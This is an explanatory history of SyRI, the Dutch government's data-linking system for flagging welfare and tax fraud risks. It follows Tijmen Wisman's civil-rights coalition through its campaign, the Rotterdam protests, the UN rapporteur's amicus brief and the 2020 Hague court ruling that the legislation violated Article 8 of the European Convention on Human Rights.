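# Tijmen Wisman and the coalition that took the Dutch SyRI fraud-detection system to court

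## Up to 2018: what SyRI did, and why Wisman and others decided to challenge it

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (System Risk Indication), to link personal data from different public bodies and pick out people, companies and addresses to investigate for possible benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. In March 2018 a coalition of civil society organisations and two writers sued the State to stop it. The Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten (Civil Rights Protection Platform, "the Platform"), chaired by the privacy scholar Tijmen Wisman, led the coalition. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague declared the legislation on SyRI's use not binding because it violated the right to respect for private life.

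### From request to risk report

SyRI produced risk reports, which identified people and companies worth investigating but did not establish that they had committed fraud. The Hague District Court set out the steps that led to a risk report in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

At least two public bodies first had to form a partnership. The eligible bodies were municipalities, the employee insurance agency UWV, the Social Insurance Bank, the tax administration, the immigration service and the inspectorate of the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment. The partners sent the minister a request stating the project's aim, the data each would supply, and the risk model they wanted to use, which was a predetermined set of indicators of increased fraud risk. Each partner judged for itself whether handing over its files was necessary and proportionate.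 A national steering group, drawn from the same bodies plus the police and the prosecution service, gave the minister non-binding advice. If the minister agreed, a notice of the start date appeared in the Government Gazette, which was the only announcement the law required.

The partners then delivered their files to the Benefits Intelligence Agency (Inlichtingenbureau), a foundation that already handled data exchange for municipalities. The agency merged the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and kept the key in a separate file. Its computers tested the coded records against the risk model. When a record was a "potential hit", the agency used the key to restore the identity and passed the data to the ministry. It then had four weeks to destroy its remaining project files.

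Until this point, no one had looked at individual cases. An analysis unit of the inspectorate now went through the decrypted hits, set aside the false ones and turned the rest into risk reports for the partners. Police and prosecutors could get the reports on request. The ministry kept them in a register for two years and did not notify the people concerned, who had to ask on their own initiative whether they were in it. Within twenty months of the start, the partners reported back on how useful the reports had been, and the analysis unit could adjust the model accordingly.

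In the explanatory note to the decree that regulated SyRI, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (2014), the minister gave the example of a project aimed at rogue temp agencies in the cleaning trade, not at benefit claimants. The tax administration would supply the firms' tax payments, the inspectorate its list of inspected and fined companies, and UWV the records of insurance premiums and work permits. The minister conceded that even in this example, matching the data could not by itself prove that a firm was crooked.

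### Seventeen kinds of data and a cut-off

The decree listed seventeen categories of data, and a project could use any of them that its partners considered necessary.

| Category | What it could include |
| --- | --- |
| Work | employment relationships |
| Administrative measures and sanctions | fines from public bodies |
| Tax | income, turnover, assets |
| Movable and immovable property | ownership of homes and vehicles |
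| Grounds for exclusion from benefits | being in prison, or evading a sentence |
| Trade | a company's activities, group structure, legal form |
| Housing | population register, rent, utility data |
| Identity | name, address, date of birth, gender |
| Civic integration | whether a person has to follow an integration programme |
| Compliance | record of obeying laws and regulations |
| Education | public funding for a person's studies |
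| Pensions | pension entitlements |
| Reintegration | duties to get back to work, and whether the person meets them |
| Debts | any debts of a person or company |
| Benefits, allowances and subsidies | financial support received |
| Permits and exemptions | environmental permits, alcohol licences |
| Health insurance | only whether a person has it |

The minister excluded medical data, but the list was still so broad that the Council of State, which advises the government on draft legislation, could hardly think of a personal detail that fell outside it. The Council said this in Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerpbesluit houdende regels voor fraudeaanpak* (2014), adding that the aim seemed to be to allow latitude rather than to set limits. The minister replied that ruling out data beforehand was undesirable because projects could have very different themes.

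How the computer got from these data to a hit was secret, because the ministry feared that people would adapt their behaviour if they knew. The State described the mechanism only during the lawsuit, and only in outline. A model consisted of indicators, links between them and a cut-off point. Each indicator was worth a number of points that depended on the purpose of the investigation, and indicators that were less likely to occur were worth more. A case that scored below the cut-off did not become a hit.

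For example, assume that points simply add up and the cut-off is 10. The indicators here are examples the government gave, but the points, the cut-off and the two people are invented. A bank account that the tax administration knows about and the municipality does not adds 4 points. Several lock-up garages and a run of newly registered vehicles together add 5. A benefit claimant who pays property tax on business premises gets 7, because that is the rarest of the three indicators. Anna matches the first two, scores 9, and remains identified only by a code. Bram matches the first and third, scores 11, and the agency restores his name. An analyst may then find that he inherited a shop and reported it as required, and drop the case. Otherwise the partners receive a risk report about him.

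A scheme like this works only if the rare circumstances are also associated with fraud. The State said that the inspectorate had validated its model and that the indicators had proved effective in practice, but it gave neither the coalition nor the court the means to check.

### A practice older than its law

Dutch authorities had been linking files for about a decade before SyRI had a legal basis. In 2003 the bodies that jointly fought fraud signed an agreement to cooperate in "intervention teams", which investigated benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal employment. A 2005 project called Waterproof checked the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. It compared water companies' consumption figures with the water boards' records, because water use can indicate how many people live at an address.

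The data protection authority objected that Waterproof did not anonymise the data. The ministry's investigation service responded by building a closed environment, which officials called the black box, for linking files and developing risk profiles. The Hague District Court says this project ended in 2010, but *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (2023), a history of the affair by the Utrecht University researcher Maranke Wieringa, dates it from 2008 to 2014 and Waterproof from 2004 to 2007. The authority also objected to the black box, because it lacked a legal ground. Both objections shaped SyRI, which used coded files and had its own statute.

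Between 2008 and 2014 the intervention teams carried out 160 projects, 22 of which used SyRI or its precursors. Of the 21 that had been completed, 19 targeted a neighbourhood, meaning that the team investigated a number of addresses in one part of a town. The minister presented this as a way to improve living conditions there, with attention to residents who avoided care they needed.

The government justified the bill that gave SyRI its statutory basis by pointing to the €153 million of social security fraud that investigators had found in 2011. It told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives, that this fraud was theft of public money and an attack on the solidarity behind the system. Municipalities, UWV and the Social Insurance Bank had proposed most of the bill's measures, according to the government's answers to written questions from the Tweede Kamer (2013).

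The Council of State had already examined the draft in December 2012. Its advice, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Advies Raad van State en nader rapport* (2013), raised many of the objections later made in the lawsuit. The Council found the purpose broad, because it covered whole fields of policy, and vague, because the word "abuse" left open whether a person had to have acted intentionally. Citizens could not foresee what the State might do with their data. The Council also considered "increased risk" too loose a test, since someone with two traits that raise the statistical chance of fraud may still be very unlikely to commit it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one claimant in a hundred commits fraud and a trait triples the risk, 97 out of a hundred people with the trait are innocent.

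The minister gave way on some of this. He cut the phrase "and related abuses" from the purpose, replaced "abuse" with "unlawful use" and added examples to the notes. He also changed the system's name from SARI, in which the A stood for "anonymous", because he accepted that the word did not describe how the system worked. He deliberately kept the purpose broad so that it would fit all the bodies that worked together.

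Parliament passed the law in 2013 without a vote, though the date is often given wrongly. The House passed the bill on 12 September without debate, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Hamerstukken* (2013), a title that refers to items the chair disposes of with a tap of the gavel. A Senate committee had no remarks, and the full Senate passed the bill in the same way on 1 October, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Hamerstukken* (2013). The Act dates from 9 October 2013 and took effect on 1 January 2014, and the decree with the detailed rules followed on 1 September 2014. Those later dates probably explain why Hendrickx, a lawyer on the case, and Wisman wrote in *The SyRI Victory* (2020) that parliament passed the law in 2014 without a single politician voting against it. The substance of their complaint still holds, and if anything the correction strengthens it. The data protection authority had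 criticised the plans in 2012, and in 2014 it advised the minister not to submit the decree in the form he proposed.

Five projects followed under the new rules, two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. Rotterdam gave up its first, about address fraud in the Afrikaanderwijk, after a month for lack of capacity. Maranke Wieringa found that the Eindhoven team had to work around SyRI for half of the investigation, because the data were poor and hard to combine, and did not use it for the other half. The final report on Capelle, from October 2018, concluded that SyRI had produced no insights beyond those other methods had already given, and nobody had pursued any of its leads. The projects in Haarlem and in the Rotterdam districts of Bloemhof and Hillesluis had just begun when the coalition went to court.

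### Wisman's case against SyRI

Wisman was an assistant professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, where he taught privacy, data analytics and internet governance. He had written his doctorate on the right to privacy and the European Union's policy on the Internet of Things (everyday objects that collect and transmit data). The Platform he chaired was a network of organisations, groups and individuals that wanted better protection of civil rights in the Netherlands, above all privacy.

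The legal basis for his objections was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its first paragraph gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. Its second paragraph allows a government to interfere with that right on two conditions. First, the interference must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee how it may affect them. Second, it must be necessary in a democratic society for one of a list of aims, which include the economic well-being of the country. To be necessary, the interference must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to it, and no less intrusive means should be sufficient. The challenge relied on the treaty because Dutch judges may test an Act of Parliament against it, but not against the Dutch constitution.

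Yet Wisman began an interview with the Asser Institute (2020), a research institute for international law in The Hague, by saying that "privacy is not the main issue". He gave the interview just before the judgment, and he was worried about the rule of law. He thought the SyRI legislation did not meaningfully limit the officials who used it. It set out "necessity" and "safeguards" in general terms, covered three wide policy areas and let the administration choose its data and apply secret models to them. He compared the reasoning behind the secrecy to that of intelligence agencies. He argued that every adult in the country was exposed to arbitrary interference, and that people who cannot tell what the State does with their information will stop trusting it.

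Wisman also objected that SyRI searched the records of people whom nobody suspected of anything. As he read the European Court of Human Rights, a government may not in principle process data on people with no link to an offence, and the exceptions mostly concern national security. SyRI kept records in code unless they produced a hit, which hid people's identities from the analyst, but their records were still searched. Although SyRI was used in only a handful of projects in a few districts, the search within each district was general, which is why Wisman spoke of a dragnet.

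Wisman's most distinctive argument was that most of what the social security system counts as fraud is not deliberate. People do not know the rules, forget to report a change in their lives, or suffer from an error by the authorities. He offered no figures for this, but he pointed to a letter in which the responsible state secretary, Tamara van Ark, wrote that social security law makes no distinction in enforcement between intentional and unintentional breaches. The Council of State had spotted this ambiguity in 2012, and the minister's decision to replace "abuse" with "unlawful use" seems to have settled it against claimants who make honest mistakes. Even a perfectly accurate risk report could therefore lead to someone being punished without knowing they had done anything wrong. A social worker had told Wisman that the Rotterdam districts under investigation used to have a help desk for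 tax and welfare forms, but that budget cuts had closed it.

Wisman therefore proposed asking people for the relevant data "at the gate", when they apply, instead of building "a high-tech surveillance system at the exit". His example, borrowed from a director at the ministry itself, was to make sure the government gets a signal when a homeowner receives rent subsidy. This would stop some errors before they cost anyone money. It is less clear how it would help with changes after the application, such as a partner who moves in a year later, and Wisman himself had listed forgotten changes as a cause. His broader wish, for a data administration that helps people avoid mistakes, would have to cover those as well.

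### The claimants

Before they sued, the future claimants filed a freedom of information request at the end of 2016 about how SyRI worked. By Maranke Wieringa's count, the request concerned 113 documents, of which the ministry released 12 in full and 52 in part, some with little more than the title legible. The released material did not include the audit reports and privacy assessments that would have shown whether the system was proportionate. The coalition turned to the court, hoping, as Hendrickx and Wisman put it, for a precedent against risk profiling and predictive policing in general.

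Privacy First's early announcement, *Coalition launches lawsuit against State over risk profiling*, named four organisations and one writer. There were seven claimants by the time of the summons, dated 27 March 2018, and Privacy First's *State sued over risk profiling of citizens* lists them all.

The NJCM, the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, brought human rights expertise, and its Public Interest Litigation Project set up the proceedings. The Platform brought its network and ran the publicity campaign. Privacy First, a foundation, could claim to stand up for the privacy of everyone in the Netherlands. KDVP, a foundation of psychotherapists and psychiatrists, had the narrower aim of defending their clients' confidentiality. SyRI excluded medical records, but it could still include a client's reintegration duties. The National Client Council (Landelijke Cliëntenraad)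 came closest to the people SyRI was checking, since its legal task is to represent users of benefit agencies in talks with those agencies and the minister.

The other two were Tommy Wieringa, an author, columnist and presenter, and Maxim Februari, a philosopher, lawyer and columnist. Both had criticised SyRI in public, and the organisers asked them to join because they were famous. Februari was originally going to be only an ambassador for the campaign, but by March he was a claimant too. The country's largest trade union federation, FNV, joined that summer, after one of the claimants appeared on a popular talk show.

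## 2018-2019: the campaign, the Rotterdam protests and the UN rapporteur's brief

On 12 January 2018, more than two months before the date on the summons, the Platform announced the lawsuit together with a campaign, Bij Voorbaat Verdacht ("Suspected in Advance"). The launch was on the evening of 19 January at De Nieuwe Liefde, a theatre in Amsterdam. According to the announcement, which Privacy First published in English, the lawyers Anton Ekker and Douwe Linders would explain the case to press and public. The other speakers were the campaign's two ambassadors, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, plus Vincent Icke, a professor at Leiden, and Aline Klingenberg of the University of Groningen.

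Tommy Wieringa began warning about SyRI before there was a court case, in language better suited to a campaign than to a summons. While PILP, the NJCM's litigation project, was still exploring a challenge, its web page *Profiling and SyRI* quoted a lecture in which he likened the government's view of people to a terrorist's, because for both "no one is innocent".

The organisers wanted a public discussion about government risk profiling in general, using SyRI as the example. They planned a website with news of the lawsuit, freedom of information requests, legal and journalistic research, and interviews with experts. An animation on the website explained in everyday language what was wrong with the system. Visitors could also read how to find out whether they were in the ministry's register of risk reports, since the ministry didn't tell people unless they asked. The information requests showed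 that the authorities had used SyRI mainly in low-income neighbourhoods, according to Vervloesem (2020) in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*. This was one of the campaign's central facts.

### Why a lawsuit needed an audience

Some of the campaigners later explained their reasoning to Elmo Voeten, a sociology student in Rotterdam. Voeten's master's thesis, *SyRI*, draws on seven anonymous interviews, three with politicians and four with people from the coalition's organisations. One interviewee said that "court cases are impossible if nobody cares", because a victory would then be worth very little. Another thought that a lawsuit attracts critical attention, that politicians start borrowing the claimants' arguments, and that claimants sometimes get what they want through politics well before a judge rules.

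In 2018 D66, a liberal party in the governing coalition, drafted a motion asking the government to publish SyRI's algorithms or, if that was impossible, to have a technical audit done. State secretary Tamara van Ark strongly advised against the motion, warning that potential offenders could adapt their behaviour. Vervloesem reports that it never came to a vote.

Publicity also cost money, and the coalition had little. Voeten mentions the expense of flyers and animations and the dependence on volunteers, though one interviewee thought unpaid people were more driven and successful than paid ones. Part of the funding came from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases about digital rights in Europe. Hendrickx and Wisman called its support "indispensable", both for the money and for the network of professionals it gave them to work with. They wrote this on the fund's own website, where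 praise is to be expected, but the network did lead to the UN rapporteur's interest in the case.

### FNV goes to Rotterdam-Zuid

The publicity brought in the trade union federation FNV, which joined in July 2018 after a claimant appeared on a talk show. FNV was new to digital rights, but it had a strong network of active members and volunteers in Rotterdam, where SyRI had just started on two southern districts. This network gave the coalition direct contact with people whose data the system was processing.

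The city had told those people through a notice in the municipal gazette. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018) announced that from 25 June 2018 the city and other public bodies would pool the data of all households in Bloemhof and Hillesluis and on the Strevelsweg. From 1 October 2018 a team would spend a year checking whether public money was going where it should. If the system flagged nothing, the data would be deleted within four weeks. The city got the system's name slightly wrong, calling it an "inventory" of risks. It also promised to combine the data "anonymously", a word the minister had already dropped from the system's name as inaccurate.

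Ronald Huissen of the Platform told Vervloesem that residents do not necessarily read such bulletins. Union volunteers therefore spread flyers, leaflets and posters, and FNV held a neighbourhood meeting and invited national newspapers to it. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Neighbourhood unites to stop invasive surveillance system*, a campaign story about the case, describes the meeting from the viewpoint of Cor de Geus, a community coordinator who stood at the back while residents asked why nobody had told them. De Geus later spoke for the targeted districts in the media. The story wrongly has residents, lawyers and the union forming a coalition before deciding to sue. The lawsuit was already months old when FNV joined.

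FNV also approached people in Hillesluis directly. By Voeten's account, campaigners asked people whether they lived there and told those who said yes that they were suspects and that "your name is most likely already on a governmental list" of fraudsters. When residents objected that this must be illegal, the campaigners could answer that a law allowed it. The interviewee explained the purpose: "You must get under the skin of these people to make them angry."

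Part of what the union told residents was true. According to the city's announcement, the project pooled data on every household in the two districts, whether or not anyone there was under suspicion, and a law permitted this. But the only list of names was the register of risk reports, and a risk report was not a finding of fraud. Nor was it "most likely" that a given resident was on the list. The local branch of the left-wing party BIJ1, which opposed the project, wrote in *Suspected in Advance in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* that the council had announced 1,200 house searches and that one household in ten could expect a visit.

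FNV told people something false about themselves to make them angry. It treated a risk score as an accusation of fraud, the same mistake the coalition feared officials would make. FNV could have said accurately, and still with some force, that the government had searched people's records without suspecting them of anything and would not tell them the result, and that they could ask whether they were in the register. It is unclear whether that message would have filled a hall.

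### Water and electricity

The Hungarian Helsinki Committee also wrote that SyRI collected data "such as their water usage and electricity bills". The decree had no separate category for either, but its housing category could include utility data, so the law did not rule out a project using them. However, water and energy companies were not among the bodies that could form a SyRI partnership, and partners could supply only data they already held.

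The idea that SyRI read people's water meters comes largely from the State. During the lawsuit, it gave low water use as an example of a discrepancy that could lead to a risk report, since a claimant who uses hardly any water may be living with somebody elsewhere. (Vervloesem points out that the claimant may also be frugal, use rainwater or have a broken meter.) In the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019), the researcher Christiaan van Veen, who attended the court hearing, traced the example the State's lawyer used there to a pilot from before SyRI, in which officials compared benefit records with drinking water companies' figures. That description fits the Waterproof project of the 2000s. SyRI could have used both water and electricity data, but neither the Committee nor Vervloesem names a SyRI project that used water data, and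 no earlier project is known to have used electricity data.

### Why the mayor stopped it

In July 2019 Rotterdam's mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, ended the investigation in Bloemhof and Hillesluis. Hendrickx and Wisman describe this as the first "battle" the coalition won. They say the union's network and the Platform's knowledge of SyRI together drew critical attention in the media and local politics, and that the mayor eventually stopped the system. They do not give his reasons.

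According to Voeten's interviews, the coalition demonstrated in front of the city hall after the neighbourhood meeting and presented a petition demanding to know why the authorities had picked this neighbourhood and what would happen to the data. The protest surprised Aboutaleb. He had not known that SyRI was also processing police information without his permission, and he stopped the project once he found out.

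The coalition gave a slightly different account in a statement before the October hearing, Privacy First's *Court hearing in case against System Risk Indication (SyRI)*. It said the mayor stopped because the ministry, unlike the city, also "wanted to use" police and healthcare data. This leaves open whether any police data had been added yet, whereas Voeten writes that the processing was under way. The mention of healthcare data is puzzling because the decree excluded medical data. Perhaps it refers only to whether somebody had health insurance. The seventeen categories did not name police files either, so the mayor had good reason to consult his lawyers if he learned of a plan to add them.

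The most telling evidence is a letter about algorithms that FNV (2021) and the Platform later sent to the Rotterdam city council. They reminded the councillors that in July 2019 a majority of them had thought the use of SyRI could continue, but Aboutaleb ended it because he seriously doubted that it was lawful. This account is more credible because the union had good reason to claim instead that its protest had swung the council, and because it was writing to people who had been present. If the letter is right, the campaign got the project debated but did not persuade most of the council, and the mayor ended the project over a legal problem he found during that debate. Hendrickx and Wisman and Voeten give accounts that are compatible with this, but none of them mentions that most councillors thought SyRI could continue.

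The timing also made it easier for Aboutaleb to give up SyRI. At the end of June 2019, the newspaper de Volkskrant had obtained evaluations of SyRI investigations and reported that the five projects announced since 2014 had not uncovered a single fraudster. The evaluators blamed flawed analyses, a shortage of staff and time, and disagreements within the government.

### Fishing for politicians

After Rotterdam, the coalition turned to the House of Representatives. It wrote to members, and Tommy Wieringa and Februari made more public appearances. FNV staged a stunt it called "fraud fishing", with a pond full of fake fish that carried photographs of former politicians who had committed fraud. Members of parliament could try to catch them with a rod while the union's vice-president urged them to go after the big fish and leave benefit claimants alone. An interviewee told Voeten that once a subject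 causes enough commotion, members of parliament feel they must comment on it, and every party wants to be first.

Vervloesem cites estimates of 150 million euros a year in welfare fraud and 22 billion in tax fraud. SyRI's legal purpose covered both, but the authorities singled out the poor when they chose where to use it.

On 29 November 2019 the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom gave SyRI its Big Brother Award for the worst invasion of privacy of the year. Carsten Herstel, a director-general at the ministry, accepted the award. In his speech he gave the example of a homeowner with a rent allowance, which Wisman later used in his own argument. Huissen, too, thought a simple check before payment would deal with such cases without a mass search.

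### The rapporteur's brief

By then SyRI had a much better-known critic in Philip Alston, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, an independent expert who examines how governments treat their poorest citizens. According to Hendrickx and Wisman, he learned of SyRI at a strategy meeting of the Digital Freedom Fund in February 2019. This fits Alston's report to the UN General Assembly, *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), which mentions that he consulted digital rights groups and scholars that month at a meeting the fund hosted in Berlin. He was collecting material on what he called the digital welfare state, meaning social security systems that increasingly rely on data and software to identify, monitor and punish people.

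The UN rapporteur's amicus brief, a written opinion from someone who is not a party to the case, was addressed to the District Court of The Hague and is dated 26 September 2019. Van Veen's project on the digital welfare state at New York University's law school helped him prepare it. Van Veen gave two reasons for the intervention. The first was that the authorities had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods of four Dutch cities, so it affected both the privacy and the social security of the poorest people there. The second was that a judgment might set a precedent abroad, since courts had rarely examined such systems. IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* notes that UN officials seldom write to Dutch courts.

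Alston began with how politicians talk about the welfare state and used this to explain his interest in the case, according to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Dutch SyRI Case*. He did not dispute that welfare fraud exists or that the State should punish it, but he objected to the State's focus on the poor. If the effort to find fraud by the poor is "highly disproportionate" to the effort aimed at other income groups, he wrote, there is "an element of victimization and discrimination" that the law should not endorse.

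This claim is conditional, and the brief's critics could fairly have asked how hard the tax authority was looking for wealthy tax evaders by other means. The gap between 150 million and 22 billion euros indicates only how large the two problems may be. Still, no SyRI project had searched a rich neighbourhood, and the court could check that part of the comparison.

Alston argued that SyRI put whole neighbourhoods under suspicion. He called it "the digital equivalent of fraud inspectors knocking on every door" and going through every person's records, while people in better-off areas faced no such scrutiny. In the coalition's paraphrase, he added that people would immediately resist such a hunt by real inspectors, but put up with the digital version because they mistakenly believe that what they don't know can't hurt them.

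The comparison accurately describes how many people SyRI reached without prior suspicion, but it is less accurate about what anyone saw. An inspector at the door learns who you are and looks around your home, whereas records in SyRI stayed coded unless they produced a hit. Coding the records did not address the inequality between districts, which was Alston's main concern. It also did not solve a statistical problem that Vervloesem raises. A government that looks for high-risk people only in places it already considers high-risk will find them there, and may take this as proof that it chose well.

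Stigma was the other part of Alston's concern with poverty. In the General Assembly report, he pointed to research with civil society groups in which fear of stigma and of being singled out came up more prominently than privacy itself. The coalition similarly reported that Rotterdam residents said they felt insulted and unfairly treated. Both findings are consistent with Wisman's remark that privacy was not the main issue. In a passage quoted by ASIL, the American Society of International Law, Alston concluded that SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society". He did not declare the harm proven, but he urged the judges to examine the system thoroughly.

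Alston's best-known warning, that societies are "stumbling zombielike into a digital welfare dystopia", comes from his General Assembly report of 11 October 2019, where it appears in the summary and again in the conclusions. The report covers the whole world, including India's biometric identity system and automated debt collection in Australia. Alston cited the SyRI brief in a footnote, as one of the cases suggesting that governments often overstate the scale of welfare fraud. Hendrickx and Wisman mistakenly attribute the warning to the brief the judges received. The mix-up is easy to understand, since the two documents came out within weeks of each other and Alston worked on both with van Veen.

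The Dutch press picked up the brief on 22 October, almost four weeks after its date, when the broadcaster NOS reported on it. DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019), which relayed the story, reported in English that Alston had told the court SyRI went against human rights because it appeared to discriminate against poor people and minorities. The press release accompanying his General Assembly report went further than the brief, which had used the phrase "potential threats". According to the release's title, the Netherlands "is building a surveillance state for the poor". The coverage was well timed for the coalition, since the hearing was a week away.

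## 2018-2020: the legal strategy, the hearing and the judgment

Anton Ekker and Douwe Linders of the law firm Deikwijs represented the coalition. PILP-NJCM presented the lawsuit as one of its own cases in *Dutch state sued for risk profiling of citizens*, and Merel Hendrickx worked on it as the project's in-house human rights lawyer. According to Privacy First, Ekker had his own firm and Linders had moved to SOLV Advocaten by the time of the hearing, but both stayed on the case. C.M. Bitter represented the State. In June 2018 Bitter also defended it in a separate case against the NJCM, the Platform and Privacy First, according to the claimants' pleading notes, Bits of Freedom's *Pleitaantekeningen* (2018).

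The coalition tried talking to the ministry before it sued. In an online question-and-answer session, *Hi, I'm Anton Ekker and I won the first case*, Ekker recalled that the officials "didn't seem to understand the privacy and other human rights issues".

### Suing over a law

A Dutch citizen who disagrees with a government decision normally goes to an administrative court. That was little use against SyRI, because a risk report was not a decision and most people would never learn of theirs. The coalition therefore went to a civil court and argued that the State was acting unlawfully by applying legislation that conflicted with treaties. Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code lets an organisation sue on behalf of others if its articles of association commit it to protecting their interests. The organisation does not have to identify a victim, and the judges can consider the legislation as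 a whole.

Meuwese (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic decision-making one case at the time*, calls this choice a "gamble", but one that offered more far-reaching remedies. By her account, it led to the first case in which a Dutch civil court halted the large-scale use of personal data in a data analysis system.

The lawyers also had to choose which rules to test the legislation against. Privacy First complained in January 2018 that the member states had built exceptions into the GDPR, the obvious candidate, to make systems like SyRI possible. The coalition hoped to get around these exceptions by relying on human rights. Article 22 GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, but it does let national law authorise them if that law contains suitable safeguards. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) point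 out in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* that the regulation's preamble names the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as a permissible purpose. Fighting fraud can also justify an interference under Article 8 ECHR, but only if the interference is necessary and proportionate.

The summons was dated 27 March 2018, and the court ruled on the FNV union's request to join the case on 26 September. According to Hendrickx and Wisman, the union's entry led to an extra round of argument, which the lawyers used as a second chance to focus on the GDPR, above all on automated decisions. FNV and the State both filed their documents on 14 November. The hearing took place on 29 October 2019, and three judges gave their decision on 5 February 2020.

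The GDPR did not yet apply when the coalition sued, and a Dutch transitional rule kept pending cases under the old law. The Hague District Court (2020) set that rule aside because an EU regulation takes precedence over national law.

### Four of seven claimants

The judges first decided who could bring a claim. The State did not dispute the standing of the NJCM, the Platform and Privacy First, but it objected to KDVP, the psychotherapists' foundation, because SyRI held no medical data. The court allowed KDVP to bring a claim because SyRI could use data on the reintegration duties of the foundation's clients.

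The National Client Council had to drop out even though the State had not objected to it. The council is a consultative body without legal personality, so it could not go to court.

The court did not admit the claims of the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari either. Because they were suing as individuals, they had to present facts showing a plausible link between their own lives and the data in SyRI. The court did not accept the argument that the law could in theory apply to anyone as sufficient. A resident of Bloemhof or Hillesluis would probably have had a better chance. Still, the writers' fame had already helped the campaign.

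As a result, no individuals were left in the case, although it concerned individual privacy. Dommering (2020), in a note on the judgment in the law reports *Nederlandse Jurisprudentie* (NJ 2020/386), considered this its most unusual feature. He compared the case to the challenge to British mass surveillance then pending before the European Court of Human Rights, in which organisations also contested possible privacy violations against large numbers of people.

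### The decision tree nobody could see

The two sides disagreed about what SyRI was. The coalition called it a dragnet that randomly linked the files of large groups of people. It also argued that the State was using data mining (searching large data sets for patterns) and deep learning (in which a computer derives its own model from examples), and cited advice from the Council of State that had linked SyRI to self-learning systems.

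The State answered that the Council was mistaken. It said SyRI used "a simple decision tree" to compare facts that public bodies already had, and officials then looked into any discrepancies. The government had told parliament that the system was not self-learning and did not predict whether somebody would commit an offence.

The court could not establish whether this was true, because the State had kept the risk model and its indicators secret and had given the judges no other information they could check. Based on what ministers had told parliament, the judges were prepared to assume that the ministry was not using deep learning or data mining at the time. But they were reviewing the legislation, and its definition of a risk model allowed both.

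The coalition lost part of this argument too. The court did not accept that the law allowed random data collection, because the list of seventeen categories, though long, was closed. The court also considered it irrelevant whether SyRI counted as "big data", a term with no clear definition.

Ekker thought the judges had struggled with the technical side, partly because the State told them so little, and that this "probably worked in our favor". He is probably right, because a short list of sensible indicators might have reassured them, and the State could not provide one while it insisted on secrecy. Appelman and colleagues warn that if the parties argue mainly about what to call a technology, they can overlook its effects on people.

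The coalition, emphatically backed by FNV, argued that a risk report amounted to an automated decision, because an analyst who only removes false hits does not exercise meaningful human judgment. The State denied this and added that the GDPR's exceptions applied in any case. The court did not decide whether Article 22 of the GDPR covered SyRI, but it found that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life, even though it has no legal consequences of its own. Its reasons included how long the ministry could keep the report and who could ask for it.

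*Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter* (Çapkurt and Schuurmans, 2021) gives a psychological reason to agree. An official who first learns that someone is a fraud risk will read all later evidence in that light and is less likely to look for an innocent explanation. The court took the effect of a risk report into account when it assessed how serious the interference was under Article 8. FNV's extra round therefore helped the coalition but did not win it a ruling on the GDPR.

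### What the State won

Both sides accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they disagreed about whether there was a "pressing social need" for SyRI. The coalition said the interference was very serious, public opinion was negative or at least reserved, and the projects had produced nothing. The government had cited €153 million in social security fraud for the original bill, and the State added between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud and €135 million in damage to society. The coalition did not contest these figures, and the judges considered them sufficient.

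One of the campaign's best facts, that the projects had not uncovered a single fraudster, carried little weight with the judges. They said that under the European Court's case law, a government does not have to prove in advance that an instrument works. That is a reasonable rule for a new instrument, but by the hearing SyRI had been in use for years and had been evaluated. Wisman's idea of checking people's data when they apply did not help either, because the coalition had not shown that such checks would make SyRI unnecessary.

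The State also successfully defended the law's purpose clause. The Council of State had called an earlier draft broad and vague, but the court found the final version specific enough and accepted that it covered many areas of policy. Ekker later said that SyRI had infringed privacy partly because "there was no clear description of goals and data categories", but that was the coalition's argument, not the court's decision. The judges objected to combining those broad goals with a huge range of data and weak supervision.

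The judges did not decide whether the SyRI legislation was clear enough for its effects to be foreseeable, a question at the centre of Wisman's case, because they thought the legislation failed the test of necessity anyway. In *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, Rachovitsa and Johann argue that digital welfare projects in general are likely to fall short of basic legality requirements, so a ruling on this point might have affected other projects too.

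### What the State lost

To support the dragnet argument, the coalition had relied mainly on European judgments about police and intelligence services intercepting communications. The court thought these cases were too different from SyRI. It took its main principle from *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 case about the police keeping DNA profiles and fingerprints. The European Court of Human Rights had said there that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance between using it and protecting private life. The Dutch government did not claim to be a pioneer, but the judges held that it had this responsibility too.

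The judges then asked whether the legislation was transparent enough for anyone to check that balance. The legislation did not specify which facts could point to an increased risk, what kind of algorithm the model used or how the inspectorate analysed the hits. Parliamentary papers contained a few examples of indicators. The State gave some more but did not explain the evidence for them. The judges also could not check the inspectorate's validation of the model.

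As a result, people with a risk report to their name could hardly defend themselves against it, and people whose data had passed through SyRI without a hit could not find out whether the State had been entitled to use that data. The State pointed out that it soon destroyed the second group's data, but the court held that openness was still necessary.

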